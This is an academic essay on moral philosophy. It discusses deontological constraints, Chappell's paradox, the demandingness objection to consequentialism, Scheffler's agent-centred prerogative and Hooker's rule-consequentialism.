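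A last strategy is to accept that the five violations are worse but deny that the surgeon may act on that fact. It uses an idea of Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law. *On the Exclusionary Scope of Razian Reasons* (Moreso, 2024) explains Raz's view that legal norms give us *protected reasons*. A protected reason combines an ordinary reason to do what the norm prescribes with an *exclusionary* reason, which is a reason not to act on considerations against doing so. Suppose two tennis players agree to accept an umpire's calls. When the umpire calls a ball out, the players have a reason to treat it as out and a reason not to act on their own opinion about where it landed.

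If the norm against killing works like this, the surgeon sets the five murders aside rather than weighing them against the young man's life. This reply can also handle Thomson's case, where the five murders would be the surgeon's own, but only if the norm excludes the surgeon's own violations as well as those of strangers.

Exclusion makes sense for the umpire because the players would otherwise argue over every close call. It is much less clear why anyone should exclude five lives from consideration. A surgeon who weighs costs and benefits might often make mistakes, but a consequentialist can say that too, and the point doesn't apply when the surgeon is certain of the facts. The encyclopedia entry, which cites 2025 work by Michael Moore, concedes that both parts of Raz's idea need considerable elaboration and defence before they are plausible.

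Some philosophers doubt that exclusionary reasons exist at all. Moore recalls in *Requiem for a Concept* that Raz called their widespread use "the only novel thesis" of the book that introduced them. Himma (2024) argues in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons* that we never need them in deliberation. If he is right, a deontologist must say that the reason not to kill outweighs the reason to prevent five killings, and explain why it weighs so much.

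### Chappell's four outcomes

Richard Yetter Chappell thinks that the usual statement of the paradox lets deontologists off too lightly. In *The Cost of Constraints* (2021), he grants them that one killing can be worse than five when someone commits it as a means to prevent the others, and then tries to derive a contradiction. Five people are each about to murder someone, and a man he calls Protagonist may be able to stop them by killing a sixth person. Chappell compares four outcomes:

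- *Five Killings.* Protagonist does nothing, and the five murders take place.
- *One Killing to Prevent Five.* Protagonist kills one person and thereby prevents the five murders.
- *Failed Prevention.* Protagonist kills one person for the same reason, but the five murders take place anyway.
- *Six Killings.* Protagonist kills his victim for fun, and the five murders take place.

Chappell assumes that we should prefer a permissible act to a wrong one, and that bystanders should share this preference. He takes the second assumption from Kieran Setiya, a philosopher who accepts constraints and thinks that if I should not harm one person to benefit others, I should not want anyone else to do so either. The argument then runs as follows:

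1. Five Killings is preferable to One Killing to Prevent Five, because it would be wrong for Protagonist to kill.
2. One Killing to Prevent Five is *vastly* preferable to Failed Prevention, where "vastly" means by more than the difference that one typical murder makes. Failed Prevention contains everything bad about the successful attempt and five more murders.
3. Failed Prevention is at least as good as Six Killings, because the same six people die and Protagonist's motive is no worse.
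4. Five Killings is not vastly preferable to Six Killings, because they differ by one typical murder.

These four claims cannot all be true. Suppose each typical murder counts as −1, so that Five Killings scores −5 and Six Killings scores −6. By claim 3, Failed Prevention scores at least −6. By claim 2, One Killing to Prevent Five scores more than one point higher than Failed Prevention, so it scores above −5. But by claim 1, it scores below −5.

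Claim 2 seems the hardest to give up. Once Protagonist has killed his victim, we should surely hope very much that the other five survive. But a deontologist who accepts claims 1, 3 and 4 has to place One Killing to Prevent Five between −5 and −6, so saving the five can improve matters by at most one murder's worth. Chappell concludes that constraints undermine themselves. We accepted them because killing is so serious, but now we have to say that it does not matter very much whether five killings happen.

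Setiya defends claim 1. When someone will be murdered unless we wrongly kill an innocent person, he thinks that "the damage has been done", and killing the innocent person only makes things worse. He accepts that even two random murders are preferable to One Killing to Prevent Five. Chappell replies that if the damage is done as soon as the murderers threaten the five, we gain little by saving them, which is the very conclusion he finds unacceptable. This reply seems fair, because the threatened people are still alive and it matters enormously to them whether they stay alive.

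### Must we prefer what is permissible?

Deontologists can avoid the contradiction more easily by rejecting claim 1. A reader of *A New Paradox of Deontology* (2020), an earlier version of the argument, distinguished preferring *that* something happen from preferring *to* do it. We could prefer that there be fewer killings, and so rank One Killing to Prevent Five above Five Killings, while holding that Protagonist must not choose to kill. One Killing to Prevent Five might then score −2 on the scale above, far higher than both Five Killings and Failed Prevention, which removes the contradiction.

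Chappell replies that this concedes most of the dispute. If everyone should want Protagonist to commit the murder, he asks, why should Protagonist care that it is "wrong"? In a post that Philosophy News republished as *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral*, he also rejects the compromise that Protagonist should prefer to respect the constraint while bystanders should prefer that he violate it. Under that compromise, a bystander on the bridge might be right to hope that someone pushes the heavy man, and even to shout "Push!", though anyone who did so would act wrongly.

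That does sound strange, but we are familiar with milder cases. We may hope that a guilty murderer goes to prison and still think that the defence lawyer must not lose the case on purpose. Above all, we want the jury to convict without the lawyer betraying the client. Similarly, another of Chappell's readers said that he would hope for a meteor, or a passing eagle, to stop the five murders. If only two outcomes are possible, he prefers the one with fewer deaths, but he does not think this commits him to wanting anyone to murder. A consequentialist will say that the lawyer's duty exists only because trials work better that way. A deontologist can reply that we base our hopes on everything that happens, whereas a duty concerns what one person may do to another.

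Deontologists can avoid the contradiction by separating preference from permission, but not if they share Setiya's view that we should want others to respect constraints too. Setiya presents his view as a form of agent-neutral consequentialism, and *Setiya on Consequentialism and Constraints* (2021) argues that it fails to capture some features of constraints. Deontologists who follow him need another answer to Chappell. They could deny that we can place all four outcomes on one scale, perhaps because how bad a killing is depends on the alternative we compare it with. They would then have to explain how to choose when all four outcomes are possible.

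Chappell takes the point about preference further in *Replacing Unfortunate Norms* (February 2026). He suggests that if deontology were true, morality would be lamentable, and well-meaning people might do more good by wrongly adopting consequentialism. Kamm would deny that there is anything to lament because she thinks we benefit from being people whom others may not sacrifice, though this is easier to believe of the young man than of the five who will be murdered.

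## How much can morality demand of a person?

Many people think act-consequentialism demands too much of us, because a theory that always requires the best available outcome seems to leave people no room for lives of their own. This objection does not depend on how we judge Transplant.

### Singer's drowning child

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) argued that people in rich countries must do far more for others than they think they must. He was writing about East Bengal, where poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people into refugees.

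If I walk past a shallow pond where a child is drowning, I must rescue the child, even though my clothes will get muddy. Singer explained this with a principle: if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. To argue for aid to refugees, he needed only a weaker version, on which we must prevent something *very* bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Looking well dressed is not morally significant, so people who buy new clothes to look well dressed ought to wear their old ones and give the money to famine relief. Singer concluded that it is wrong not to give this money, though most of us would call the gift charity.

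The child is nearby and the refugees are far away, but Singer argued that distance matters only if it makes our help less effective, and that relief workers can direct aid to a refugee in Bengal almost as well as we could deliver it on our own street. Millions of other people could also help the refugees, but that doesn't excuse me from helping, just as I may not leave the child in the pond because other people are standing around doing nothing. A more careful version of this objection is that I need give only £5, because if everyone in my position gave that much, there would be enough for all the refugees. But not everyone will, so giving a second £5 will prevent more suffering.

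A deontologist could accept Singer's principle. It requires us to prevent bad things rather than to produce the best outcome, and it makes an exception when preventing them would mean doing something comparably wrong in itself, as the surgeon would in Transplant. Even so, the stronger version would require us to keep giving until giving more would cause us as much suffering as it relieved. Singer accepted that, as the world is, we ought to work full time to relieve great suffering.

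### Is this too much to ask?

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, my old shoes are dirty but serviceable, and I want a new pair that costs $100. Suppose a charity would use that $100 to save someone's life. Buying the shoes then looks as bad as leaving the child in the pond. But saving the child only dirties one set of clothes, whereas I could make the same argument about every later purchase, every evening of television and my choice of career. People who agree about the pond may reasonably balk at taking the argument that far.

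Some consequentialists accept the conclusion and say that most of what well-off people do is wrong. Singer would say that people who find this incredible are judging the argument by the standards it challenges. Where people admire a rich man for giving away 5% of his income, a proposal to give away half will seem absurd, but it might seem stingy in a society that expected more. Braddock (2013), in *Defusing the demandingness objection*, argues that the causes of our intuitions about demandingness make them unreliable. Self-interest may be one such cause, since the people who find the demand excessive are usually the ones who would have to pay.

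Sidgwick and J. O. Urmson worried that if we tell people they must give away everything they do not need, they may stop obeying even the rule against murder. Singer thought this unlikely, and pointed out that it concerns what we should demand of *others*. Ann can't excuse her own failure to give by saying that a stricter public code would make other people behave badly. (Rule-consequentialists can make more of the point, because they count the cost of teaching a rule when they decide what the rule should be.)

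Mill held that an act is wrong only if the person who does it is liable to punishment for it, and punishing people for every failure to do their best would not maximize utility. On this view, Ann *ought* to give the $100 but does nothing wrong by buying shoes. This makes the theory less harsh about blame, but it helps Ann little if she wants to do what she ought to do, because she still ought to spend almost nothing on herself.

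### George and Jim

Bernard Williams made a different complaint in his half of *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), using two cases.

George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health and small children. His wife has to work to support them, and the strain is harming the children. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such research, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples, who will probably advance the research faster.

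Jim, a botanist on an expedition, arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives as a warning to protesters. The captain offers Jim, as a guest, the privilege of shooting one captive himself, after which the others will go free. If Jim declines, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. Jim cannot overpower the soldiers, and the captives are begging him to accept.

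Williams thought that utilitarians must tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot, and must find both answers obvious. He thought they were wrong about George and probably right about Jim, but he did not think the answer about Jim was obvious, or right only because nineteen more people would live.

According to Williams, consequentialists are committed to *negative responsibility*, the view that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. In his example, Pedro will shoot twenty people unless Jim shoots one of them. If Jim refuses, he is as responsible for the twenty deaths as he would be for the one if he fired. Williams objected that this ignores Pedro's role. Jim does not make Pedro shoot, and Pedro has intentions of his own, yet on the utilitarian view Pedro's plans determine what Jim must do.

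Williams objects that utilitarianism requires George to treat his opposition to the weapons he would work on as one more source of satisfaction or discomfort, and to drop it when the total comes out against it. The objection is not about how much George must sacrifice, since the job would give him a decent salary and relieve his family. A utilitarian may reply that George's distress is already counted, and that he should turn the job down if the work would make him miserable enough. But George sees his revulsion as a sign that the work is wrong, and if he came to see it only as an unpleasant feeling, he would already have given up his own moral view. Williams called this demand an attack on a person's *integrity*, because it separates people's actions from their convictions.

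He also doubted that utilitarians could consistently count such distress at all. Suppose most people in a society are so prejudiced that they cannot bear to know a small minority lives among them. If their discomfort counts, it might justify removing the minority. A utilitarian can avoid this result by ignoring any distress that depends on views utilitarians regard as irrational. But then the utilitarian must also ignore George's distress at taking the job, if utilitarianism recommends taking it.

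Scheffler takes Williams's objection to be that consequentialists let us devote time and energy to our projects only *in strict proportion* to their impersonal value, though nobody comes to care about a marriage or a cause in that way. He points out that the objection can't merely be that George might have to give up his convictions, because on every theory except egoism, people must abandon their projects if enough is at stake for others. Scheffler's version of the objection applies to every act-consequentialist theory, whatever it counts as good. It supports options but not constraints, because someone whose deepest project is to do the most good can pursue it with perfect integrity.

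### Can a consequentialist be a good friend?

Peter Railton's 1984 reply applies the distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure to love and friendship. Consequentialists can act on their love for particular people without calculating, if living this way does more good. Railton's example is Juan, who spends money on an extra trip to see his wife, Linda, because she is feeling low. He would have done more good by giving the fare to a charity to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton allows that the trip may be wrong. But if Juan were able to cancel it coolly, he might be a worse husband and do less good over his life, so his actual character may be the one a consequentialist would want him to have. Juan is a consequentialist because he would try to change if he came to think that his way of life could not be justified.

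Railton's account helps with another of Williams's examples, in which a man can save either his drowning wife or a drowning stranger. Williams said that a husband who stops to work out whether morality allows him to favour his wife has "one thought too many". Railton's consequentialist can save his wife without stopping to work this out.

George's case is harder. The world may be better off with chemists who would never work on weapons, and if so, a consequentialist can admire George for refusing. But his refusal was still wrong by the consequentialist criterion. Railton shows that consequentialists need not be cold or preoccupied with totals, but he does not make the standard itself less demanding, since Juan would still have done more good by spending his fare on a well.

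### Doing enough good

Michael Slote proposed *satisficing* consequentialism, which holds that an act is right if its outcome is good enough, even if a better one was available. On this view, Ann may buy the shoes if she has already given enough to other charities.

Ben Bradley objected in 2006 that theories that require only a good enough outcome permit people to prevent good gratuitously. Suppose ten people are in the water and saving eight counts as good enough. A lifeboat is about to save all ten, but Ann sends a false signal that makes it miss two, though she gains nothing. Eight people survive, so these theories permit her act.

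*Progressive* consequentialists say instead that we must make the world better than it would be if we did nothing. On this view, the false signal is wrong. But if Ann could throw out ten life jackets as easily as one, she would improve the world by throwing only one, and it seems outrageous that she may stop there. The trouble with both theories is that they let people do less than the best even when doing the best requires no sacrifice. It would be more natural to excuse Ann only when she has something to lose, but then she may do less because of what she would sacrifice, not because the outcome is good enough.

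Alastair Norcross makes a more radical proposal, *scalar* consequentialism, on which acts are better or worse but there is no further fact about which of them are right. Giving $1,000 to charity is better than giving $100 and worse than giving $10,000. The theory doesn't set an amount that a person must give, so it can't set an unreasonable one.

But we often want to know whether we *must* do something. Someone standing beside the pond needs to know more than that rescuing the child is much better than walking on. Norcross has tried to keep a use for the word "right" by letting its standard vary with context. In *Is Norcross Right about Right?*, Kagan objects that Norcross uses "scalar consequentialism" inconsistently, sometimes for a view that rejects all claims about rightness and sometimes for one that should accept this contextual account. He also finds Norcross's arguments against the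 traditional accounts of rightness unpersuasive. And if we have most reason to do whatever is best, Ann still has most reason to give until it hurts, even though the theory no longer implies that she acts wrongly if she doesn't.

### Scheffler's prerogative

Kagan uses two examples to show that it is hard to defend an option without proving too much. David Heyd held that we cannot compare how strong our reasons are to pursue our own ends and to help others. This would explain why Ann may choose either, but it would also stop us from saying that a child's life outweighs her clean clothes. Thomas Nagel allowed the comparison and thought that our personal reasons are sometimes stronger. But then Ann would be acting against the stronger reasons if she nobly gave up the piano to do more good.

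Scheffler's hybrid theory avoids both problems by allowing people to give their own interests extra weight without requiring them to. He calls this permission an agent-centred prerogative. It could not just be a protected zone, in which people must do what is best half the time and may do anything they like the other half. Each person would then be a perfect consequentialist half the time and a perfect egoist the other half, and would be permitted to torture people during the free half.

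Instead, Scheffler lets each person count their own interests up to *M* times as heavily as anyone else's. Ann may do the act she prefers, P, unless there is an alternative, A, that meets two conditions:

1. A has a better outcome than P when everyone's interests count equally.
2. The net loss to others if she does P instead of A is more than *M* times her own net loss if she does A instead of P.

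Suppose that *M* is 10. Ann has $10,000, which is worth 6 units of well-being to her, and by giving it away she could save a stranger who would otherwise lose 50 units by dying. Under act-consequentialism she must give the money, since 50 is more than 6. Under the hybrid theory she may multiply her own loss by *M*, which makes it 60, so she may keep the money. If the same sum would save two such strangers, they would lose 100 units between them, and she would have to give it. In either case she is free to give. If *M* were 1, the theory would be the same as act-consequentialism, and as *M* rises it comes closer to egoism.

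The prerogative lets Ann pursue her friendships and ambitions, but no constraint limits what she may do for the general good. Scheffler's theory would let her break a promise whenever doing so led to a better outcome. He suggests that it might not let her break one merely for her own benefit, since she gives up the right to put her own interests first when she promises.

Scheffler defends such a permission by arguing that people naturally care about their own projects far more than an impartial observer would, and that a moral theory can reasonably respond by freeing them from the demand always to do what is best. Kagan doubts that this is a reason at all. Consequentialists can already take account of people's attachments by counting the loss of a cherished project as a serious one. Going further and permitting whatever people are already inclined to do would quickly lead to egoism. Kagan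 offers Scheffler two better arguments, without endorsing either. One is that a requirement must be capable of motivating us, and a requirement always to do what is best may not be. The other is that commitments and close relationships are valuable and need some freedom to exist. The appeal to relationships seems more promising, but Railton's consequentialist values them too, so the argument would have to show that they need real permission and not just a habit of not calculating consequences.

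### The rich uncle

Kagan's best-known objection is that the prerogative depends only on the size of people's gains and losses, not on who causes them. Suppose Ann will inherit $10,000 if her rich uncle dies. The money is again worth 6 units to her, and he would lose 50 by dying. The prerogative lets her multiply her 6 units by 10, and since 60 is more than 50, it permits her to kill him.

If we lowered *M* to 5, the limit would be 30 and the killing would be wrong. But Ann would also have to give up her own $10,000 to save the stranger, and most people think she need not. Any *M* high enough to permit her to keep the money would also permit her to kill for it.

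Scheffler first answers that the numbers are unrealistic. For a normal person, killing an uncle brings horror, guilt and the risk of prison. If these reduced Ann's net gain to 2 units, the limit would be 20 and she would have to leave him alone. Not harming people also usually requires much less sacrifice than saving them. I can refrain from posting poisoned food to distant strangers without giving anything up, but I would have to spend a great deal to keep them from starving.

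That makes the objection less sweeping, but Ann's cousin might be a contented psychopath who would feel no guilt and never get caught. Scheffler replies that someone who can kill without guilt may still not be better off for doing it. That may be true, but the killer's welfare seems to be the wrong consideration. Ann's uncle has a complaint against being killed for his money, and its strength should not depend on how the killing would affect his killer.

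Scheffler also observes that a world in which people felt free to kill for profit would be far worse than one in which they merely kept their savings. But his formula applies to one act at a time, and no single murder has such catastrophic results. To use this observation, he would have to apply the prerogative to general rules instead of acts.

The most direct repair is a *no-harm* prerogative. Ann may favour her own interests, but she may harm someone only if doing so has the best outcome of all the available acts. She may therefore keep her $10,000 but may not kill her uncle. The surgeon in Transplant may still operate, because operating would have the best outcome.

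Critics may say that this version is inconsistent. If harming people is bad enough to rule out doing it for profit, why may we do it to save five lives? Scheffler answers that there could be reasons to forbid harm for personal gain that do not apply to harm for the greater good. Rules against harming are easier to teach and obey than rules that require us to prevent harm. So if we permit some acts that fall short of the best, it makes sense to exclude those that harm people. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but ease of teaching seems a weak explanation of why Ann may not murder her uncle.

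The repaired theory also has an odd result, which Scheffler accepts. Suppose Edward has three options. The first, which he would enjoy most, harms nobody and has the worst outcome, but the prerogative permits it. The second has a better outcome but would harm someone, and the third has the best outcome but would ruin his life. Edward may choose the first or the third but not the second, even though the second is better for the world than the first. This prohibition is very like a constraint, which the theory was designed to do without.

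Scheffler mainly uses the hybrid theory to challenge both sides. He asks deontologists for a rationale for constraints as good as the one he offers for options, and he asks consequentialists why morality should be wholly impersonal. He never claimed that the theory matches common sense. Other philosophers derive options by ranking outcomes twice, once morally and once from the agent's own point of view.

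### Whose costs count?

Deontologists do not usually think that a duty lapses just because fulfilling it requires a great sacrifice. Suppose that Sally will die without a new kidney, and that Joe could give her one of his and live a decent but reduced life. If Joe refuses, common-sense morality forbids Sally to kidnap him and take the kidney, so it requires her to die. An absolute ban on torture could be just as hard to obey. If a gang will kill Ann's child unless she tortures a stranger, an absolutist says that she must let her child die.

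Sobel, in *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*, uses the case of Joe and Sally to question the demandingness objection itself. Consequentialists say that Joe must give up the kidney, and critics reply that this is too much to ask of him. But Sally could say that a morality that allows Joe to refuse is too demanding on *her*, since she will die if he does. *Intuitions and the Demands of Consequentialism* makes the same point by comparing the size of the losses, noting that death is a greater loss than a slightly lower standard of living. The blog post *Is Consequentialism More Demanding?* (2016) applies the point to charity, arguing that supposedly moderate views impose far greater losses on the world's worst-off people than consequentialism would impose on the rich.

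The critics must therefore think that costs a morality *requires* people to bear matter more than costs it *allows* to befall them. Sobel argues that anyone who thinks this has already rejected consequentialism, so the demandingness objection cannot be the reason for rejecting it. He argues similarly about integrity, since we sympathise with people whose projects keep them from helping others but not with people whose projects require them to injure others.

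A critic might answer that consequentialism demands more *over a lifetime*, because it requires repeated sacrifices. That is true for people who are well off. But Sally's losses also add up over a lifetime when morality permits others not to help her. If everyone complied fully with act-consequentialism, the average person would do at least as well as under any rival theory.

Sobel seems right that the objection cannot stand alone, but deontologists can supply what it lacks, for example with Woollard's account of doing and allowing harm. If Joe's body belongs to him, Sally's need does not give her a claim on his kidney, and he wrongs nobody by keeping it. But ownership can't be the full explanation, because my clothes belong to me too, and I still have to ruin them to save the child in the pond. A defender of options therefore needs some independent reason to treat Joe's loss differently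 from Sally's, and must also say how large a loss has to be before the duty to help ends.

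## Can a concern for outcomes justify living by rules?

Railton's Juan visits his wife without working out whether the trip does the most good, and most consequentialists think people should be equally uncalculating about promises, property and killing. They disagree about what this implies for right and wrong. *Two-level* consequentialists judge each act by its outcome, but recommend that people normally follow rules when deciding what to do. *Rule-consequentialists* hold that an act is wrong if the best rules forbid it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), George Berkeley was arguably the first rule-consequentialist. He wrote in 1712 that we should be guided by the public good when we frame general rules, but must always follow those rules in practice.

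In Transplant, where the surgeon knows that killing the young man would save the five and that nobody would find out, two-level consequentialists must say operating is right, but rule-consequentialists can say it is wrong. If most people accepted a code that let surgeons kill patients to save more lives, many of us would be afraid to see a doctor. The best code therefore forbids such killings, including this one.

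### Hare's two levels of thinking

R. M. Hare gave the best-known version of the two-level view in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At the *intuitive* level, we follow fairly simple principles that we learned when we were young, and feel guilty if we break them. At the *critical* level, we reason about outcomes to choose these principles and to settle conflicts between them. Hare imagined an "archangel" with complete knowledge and no biases, who could make every decision at the critical level. A "prole" who could not reason critically at all would have to rely on principles chosen by other people. Real people are somewhere in between, and Hare thought they should usually stay at the intuitive level.

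He also used the distinction to explain why strange cases trouble us. A good upbringing makes us recoil from killing, because killing people hardly ever does more good than harm. Our reaction is then a poor guide to a case that leaves out all the usual harms. This is one possible explanation of the reaction. A deontologist can agree that we learned to recoil from killing, but think that in doing so we learned to respect people's claims over their own bodies.

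Consequentialists give four reasons against trying to calculate which act is best in each case:

1. We usually don't know what each available act would lead to, and we may not even know what all the available acts are.
2. Finding out may cost more than it is worth. Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, imagines spending months choosing between two cheap bicycles while losing 45 minutes every working day by walking.
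3. We make mistakes, especially in a hurry, and we tend to underestimate harms to others from acts that would benefit us.
4. If we knew that other people would lie, steal or attack us whenever they had convinced themselves that it was for the best, we could not trust them.

The last reason is the most controversial. Harsanyi thought trust would break down if everyone made decisions by calculating outcomes, while Peter Singer and David Lewis argued in 1972 that it would survive. But Hooker thinks each of the four reasons would be enough by itself to rule out calculation as an everyday method.

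These reasons support a policy of never considering such an operation, because surgeons who believe they are in a case like Transplant are far more likely to have overlooked something than to be right. They don't show that the surgeon in Transplant would be wrong to operate, since we have stipulated that this surgeon knows the facts.

### When good rules lead to wrong acts

Good rules can conflict with the two-level consequentialist's criterion, as they did when Carol kept her promise. In Hooker's example, Ann's boss asks whether she left work early yesterday. She did, but nobody saw her leave, and she is nearly certain that the truth will annoy her boss and cause tension between them. Lying would have higher expected value. Ann tells the truth because she has learned not to lie except to prevent a disaster, and by the two-level consequentialist's criterion she acts wrongly.

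Such conflicts are less common if we judge acts by their expected value instead of their actual results, because even a small risk of getting caught can give a lie a lower expected value than the truth. But they could in principle be very common. Suppose one set of rules would lead people to perform the best available act 990 times and cause 10 disasters, while another would lead to 1,000 acts that each fall slightly short of the best. The second set might well do more good in total. A consequentialist would then have to recommend it, even though each of those 1,000 acts would be wrong.

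Many act-consequentialists are *global* consequentialists, who assess everything directly by its own consequences, including rules, motives and blame as well as acts. They say that we should blame Ann if and only if blaming her would do the most good. It might therefore be right to blame her for telling the truth, which her upbringing had taught her to do. If she had lied, it might have been right to blame her too, even though lying was the right act. And if a surgeon secretly killed a patient to save five others, global consequentialists would probably have to say that the surgeon acted rightly and that anyone who found out should demand a prison sentence.

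Hooker concedes that these claims are consistent, but finds them extremely counterintuitive. We can easily accept that the best training for a tennis player will sometimes produce a bad shot. A similar claim about blame is harder to accept, because blaming people normally involves thinking they did something wrong without a good excuse. A global consequentialist who blames someone for doing the right thing must either pretend to think this or use the word "blame" for something more like a penalty.

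### Sidgwick's secret morality

In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick asked when a utilitarian may break a rule that people generally ought to keep. Some exceptions would do no harm even if everyone made them. A voter who lies about how he voted in a secret ballot makes other people's statements about their votes less reliable, but that only helps to keep the ballot secret. Such exceptions just replace a simple rule with a more complicated one.

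Other exceptions are acceptable only if they remain rare. If everyone chose celibacy, the human race would die out, but we let people choose it because we know that most won't. A utilitarian might justify a useful lie in the same way, on the ground that most people will go on telling the truth. Sidgwick thought that this reasoning could be sound, but only rarely. People will still want to marry if we all agree that celibacy is permissible, because that desire does not depend on any moral belief. But their reluctance to lie depends on believing that lying is wrong, and it would fade if everyone agreed that anyone may lie.

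It follows that an act may be right in secret and wrong in public. Sidgwick added that this opinion "should itself be kept comparatively secret". A utilitarian might even reasonably want most people to reject utilitarianism, if they would apply it badly. Sidgwick admitted that these conclusions were paradoxical, but thought the paradoxes would disappear in a community of enlightened utilitarians. He also argued that common sense accepts something similar about rebellions. Most people think that rebellion is sometimes necessary, but also that governments should always resist it and severely punish the leaders of failed rebellions, because otherwise people would rebel without good cause.

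Bernard Williams called this view "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. In *Secrecy in consequentialism*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick and discuss a surgeon who is about to perform a delicate brain operation on a patient whose organs could save four others. According to the blog post *Singer and the Noble Lie*, they accept the unwelcome implication that killing the patient could be right if it stayed secret.

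Their opponents think people must be able to publicly acknowledge a moral rule, teach it to their children and use it to justify their conduct to each other. This *publicity condition* goes back to Kant, and Rawls made it prominent. Hooker defends it in *Publicity in morality* (2010), a reply to de Lazari-Radek and Singer. They accept that consequentialists usually have strong reasons to be open about ethics, so the dispute is about whether a principle that nobody should publicly teach could still be the true account of right and wrong.

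Voiron and Puumala (2025), in *Climate Esoteric Morality and the Problem of Inconsequentialism*, distinguish several kinds of secrecy. Hiding a principle is more troubling than hiding an act. Someone who shelters refugees from a murderous government has to do so in secret, but can defend the principle openly elsewhere. Voiron and Puumala consider a consequentialist who believes that one person's greenhouse gas emissions do no harm, and argue that this consequentialist should keep quiet about that belief and tell people to cut their emissions whether or not doing so makes a difference.

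People can be wrong about morality without knowing it, so a principle may be true even if we should not teach it. But Sidgwick's view depends on some people being able to tell that they are enlightened enough to make secret exceptions. The third reason against calculating is also a reason to expect people to be especially bad at judging this about themselves. A consistent two-level consequentialist should therefore distrust nearly everyone who claims the right to make such exceptions, while still allowing that an infallible surgeon could have it.

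### Hooker's ideal code

Brad Hooker developed the most influential recent version of rule-consequentialism in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000). In *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, Woollard (2022) quotes a formula that Hooker refined in 2005. Roughly, an act is wrong if it breaks the code that would have the greatest expected value if the overwhelming majority of people everywhere, in each new generation, internalized it. Hooker measures value by well-being, with some priority for the worst off.

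Hooker uses *expected* value because he thinks wrongness and blame go together. We can't fairly blame people for following a code whose bad effects nobody could have foreseen. If two codes have equally high expected value, he prefers the one closer to conventional morality, since social changes often have unexpected effects and most of these seem to be bad.

People *internalize* a rule when it shapes their motives and dispositions, so that they feel reluctant to break it and guilty if they do. Earlier rule-consequentialists had asked only what would happen if people *complied* with a rule, but accepting a rule can have effects beyond those of complying with it. Suppose a code permits surgeons to kill one patient to save five, and by chance no surgeon ever gets the opportunity. The permission doesn't change what surgeons do, but patients who know about it will still be anxious. Similarly,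 parents who accepted a rule against favouring their own children might have to suppress their affection for them, which would harm the whole family even if the parents' spending never changed.

Rules also take effort to teach. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Code A is simple and undemanding, while Code B is more complicated and more demanding. Once people had accepted them, A would have a value of *n* and B a value of *n* + 5. If the burden of teaching is 1 for A and 7 for B, A is worth *n* − 1 overall and B only *n* − 2, so A is the better code. This gives rule-consequentialists a reason to prefer a fairly short list of fairly simple rules.

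Hooker counts the burden of teaching *new generations* because he does not want old prejudices to affect the result. If we counted the burden of persuading sexists to change their minds, a sexist society would have a reason to keep some of its sexist rules. But Hooker's formula avoids counting existing prejudices only by leaving it unclear what the teachers themselves believe. If they already accept the ideal code, we need to explain how they came to accept it, and if they don't, teaching rules that conflict with their own will be a burden on them.

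The difficulty of teaching the code also limits how much it can demand. Children start out caring mainly about themselves and a few other people, and it would be extremely hard to make them care equally about everyone. Hooker concludes that the best code requires sacrifices that add up to something significant over a lifetime, but no more. On this view, Ann acts rightly in buying her new shoes if she has done her part for strangers.

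Robert Noggle objected that a lifetime limit has very odd implications. Someone who had already reached the limit could apparently leave the child in Singer's pond to drown, because even muddying their clothes would be a further sacrifice. Hooker accepts that any limit implies a point at which a person may refuse to do more. Woollard agrees with Noggle, and proposes that rule-consequentialists distinguish between types of rescue instead of setting one total for all rescues. These distinctions would fit most people's judgements much better, but rule-consequentialists would have to show that a code containing them is still easy enough to teach.

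### The disaster clause

Hooker's code includes a rule that we should prevent disasters, even if we have to break other rules to do so. Woodard (2022), in *Reasons for Rule Consequentialists*, uses a series of cases to explain how this rule works. You have promised to celebrate a friend's birthday, but you could prevent a harm to someone else by breaking the promise. If the harm is tiny, you should keep the promise, and if it is a disaster, you should break it. In between, it may be hard to say what you should do.

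How bad a harm must be to count as a disaster depends on which rule we would have to break to prevent it. A small disaster can justify breaking a small promise, but stealing requires a larger disaster, and seriously injuring an innocent person requires a much larger one. Woollard shows why a single standard would not work. If one death never counted as a disaster, we would not be allowed to break a promise to save a life, but if it always counted, we would be allowed to cut off one person's legs to save another's life. In Transplant, the deaths of five patients are presumably not a large enough disaster to justify killing a sixth person, although the destruction of a city might be.

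Leonard Kahn raised the problem of how much harm must be at stake before someone should break a rule. Suppose that a demon will torture eight million Londoners for a year unless John lies to Harriet. John should obviously lie. If we reduce the number of Londoners one at a time, there must apparently be a last case in which he should lie, but it seems arbitrary that a single victim could make the difference. Kahn answers that there is an exact point, and that it depends on whether letting everyone break the rule in such a case would do more good than harm.

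Woollard thinks that John should lie to save even one Londoner from a year of torture, so the puzzle needs a more serious wrong, such as cutting off Harriet's finger. She argues that the best code would not contain an exact number, because people would find it hard to memorise different numbers for different rules, and even harder to believe that one extra victim made a massive moral difference. She thinks that the line is vague, and that predicting this counts in favour of Hooker's theory. That seems a good answer, because nearly everyone's moral judgements are vague in such cases.

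### Why 90 per cent?

Hooker tests codes by imagining that about 90% of people in each new generation internalize them. He does not use 100% because a world of perfectly moral people would not need rules about punishment, self-defence or what to do about liars. Since every rule takes effort to teach, the best code for that world would leave these rules out, and people in the real world would then have no guidance about how to deal with criminals.

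Michael Ridge objected in 2006 that choosing 90% rather than 99% or 75% is arbitrary. Hooker and Fletcher (2008), in *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, describe the figure as a compromise. It should be high enough to preserve the idea that moral rules are for everyone, and low enough to make us think seriously about people who reject them. They admit that these requirements do not single out 90%, but think the objection has little force if the resulting rules are plausible.

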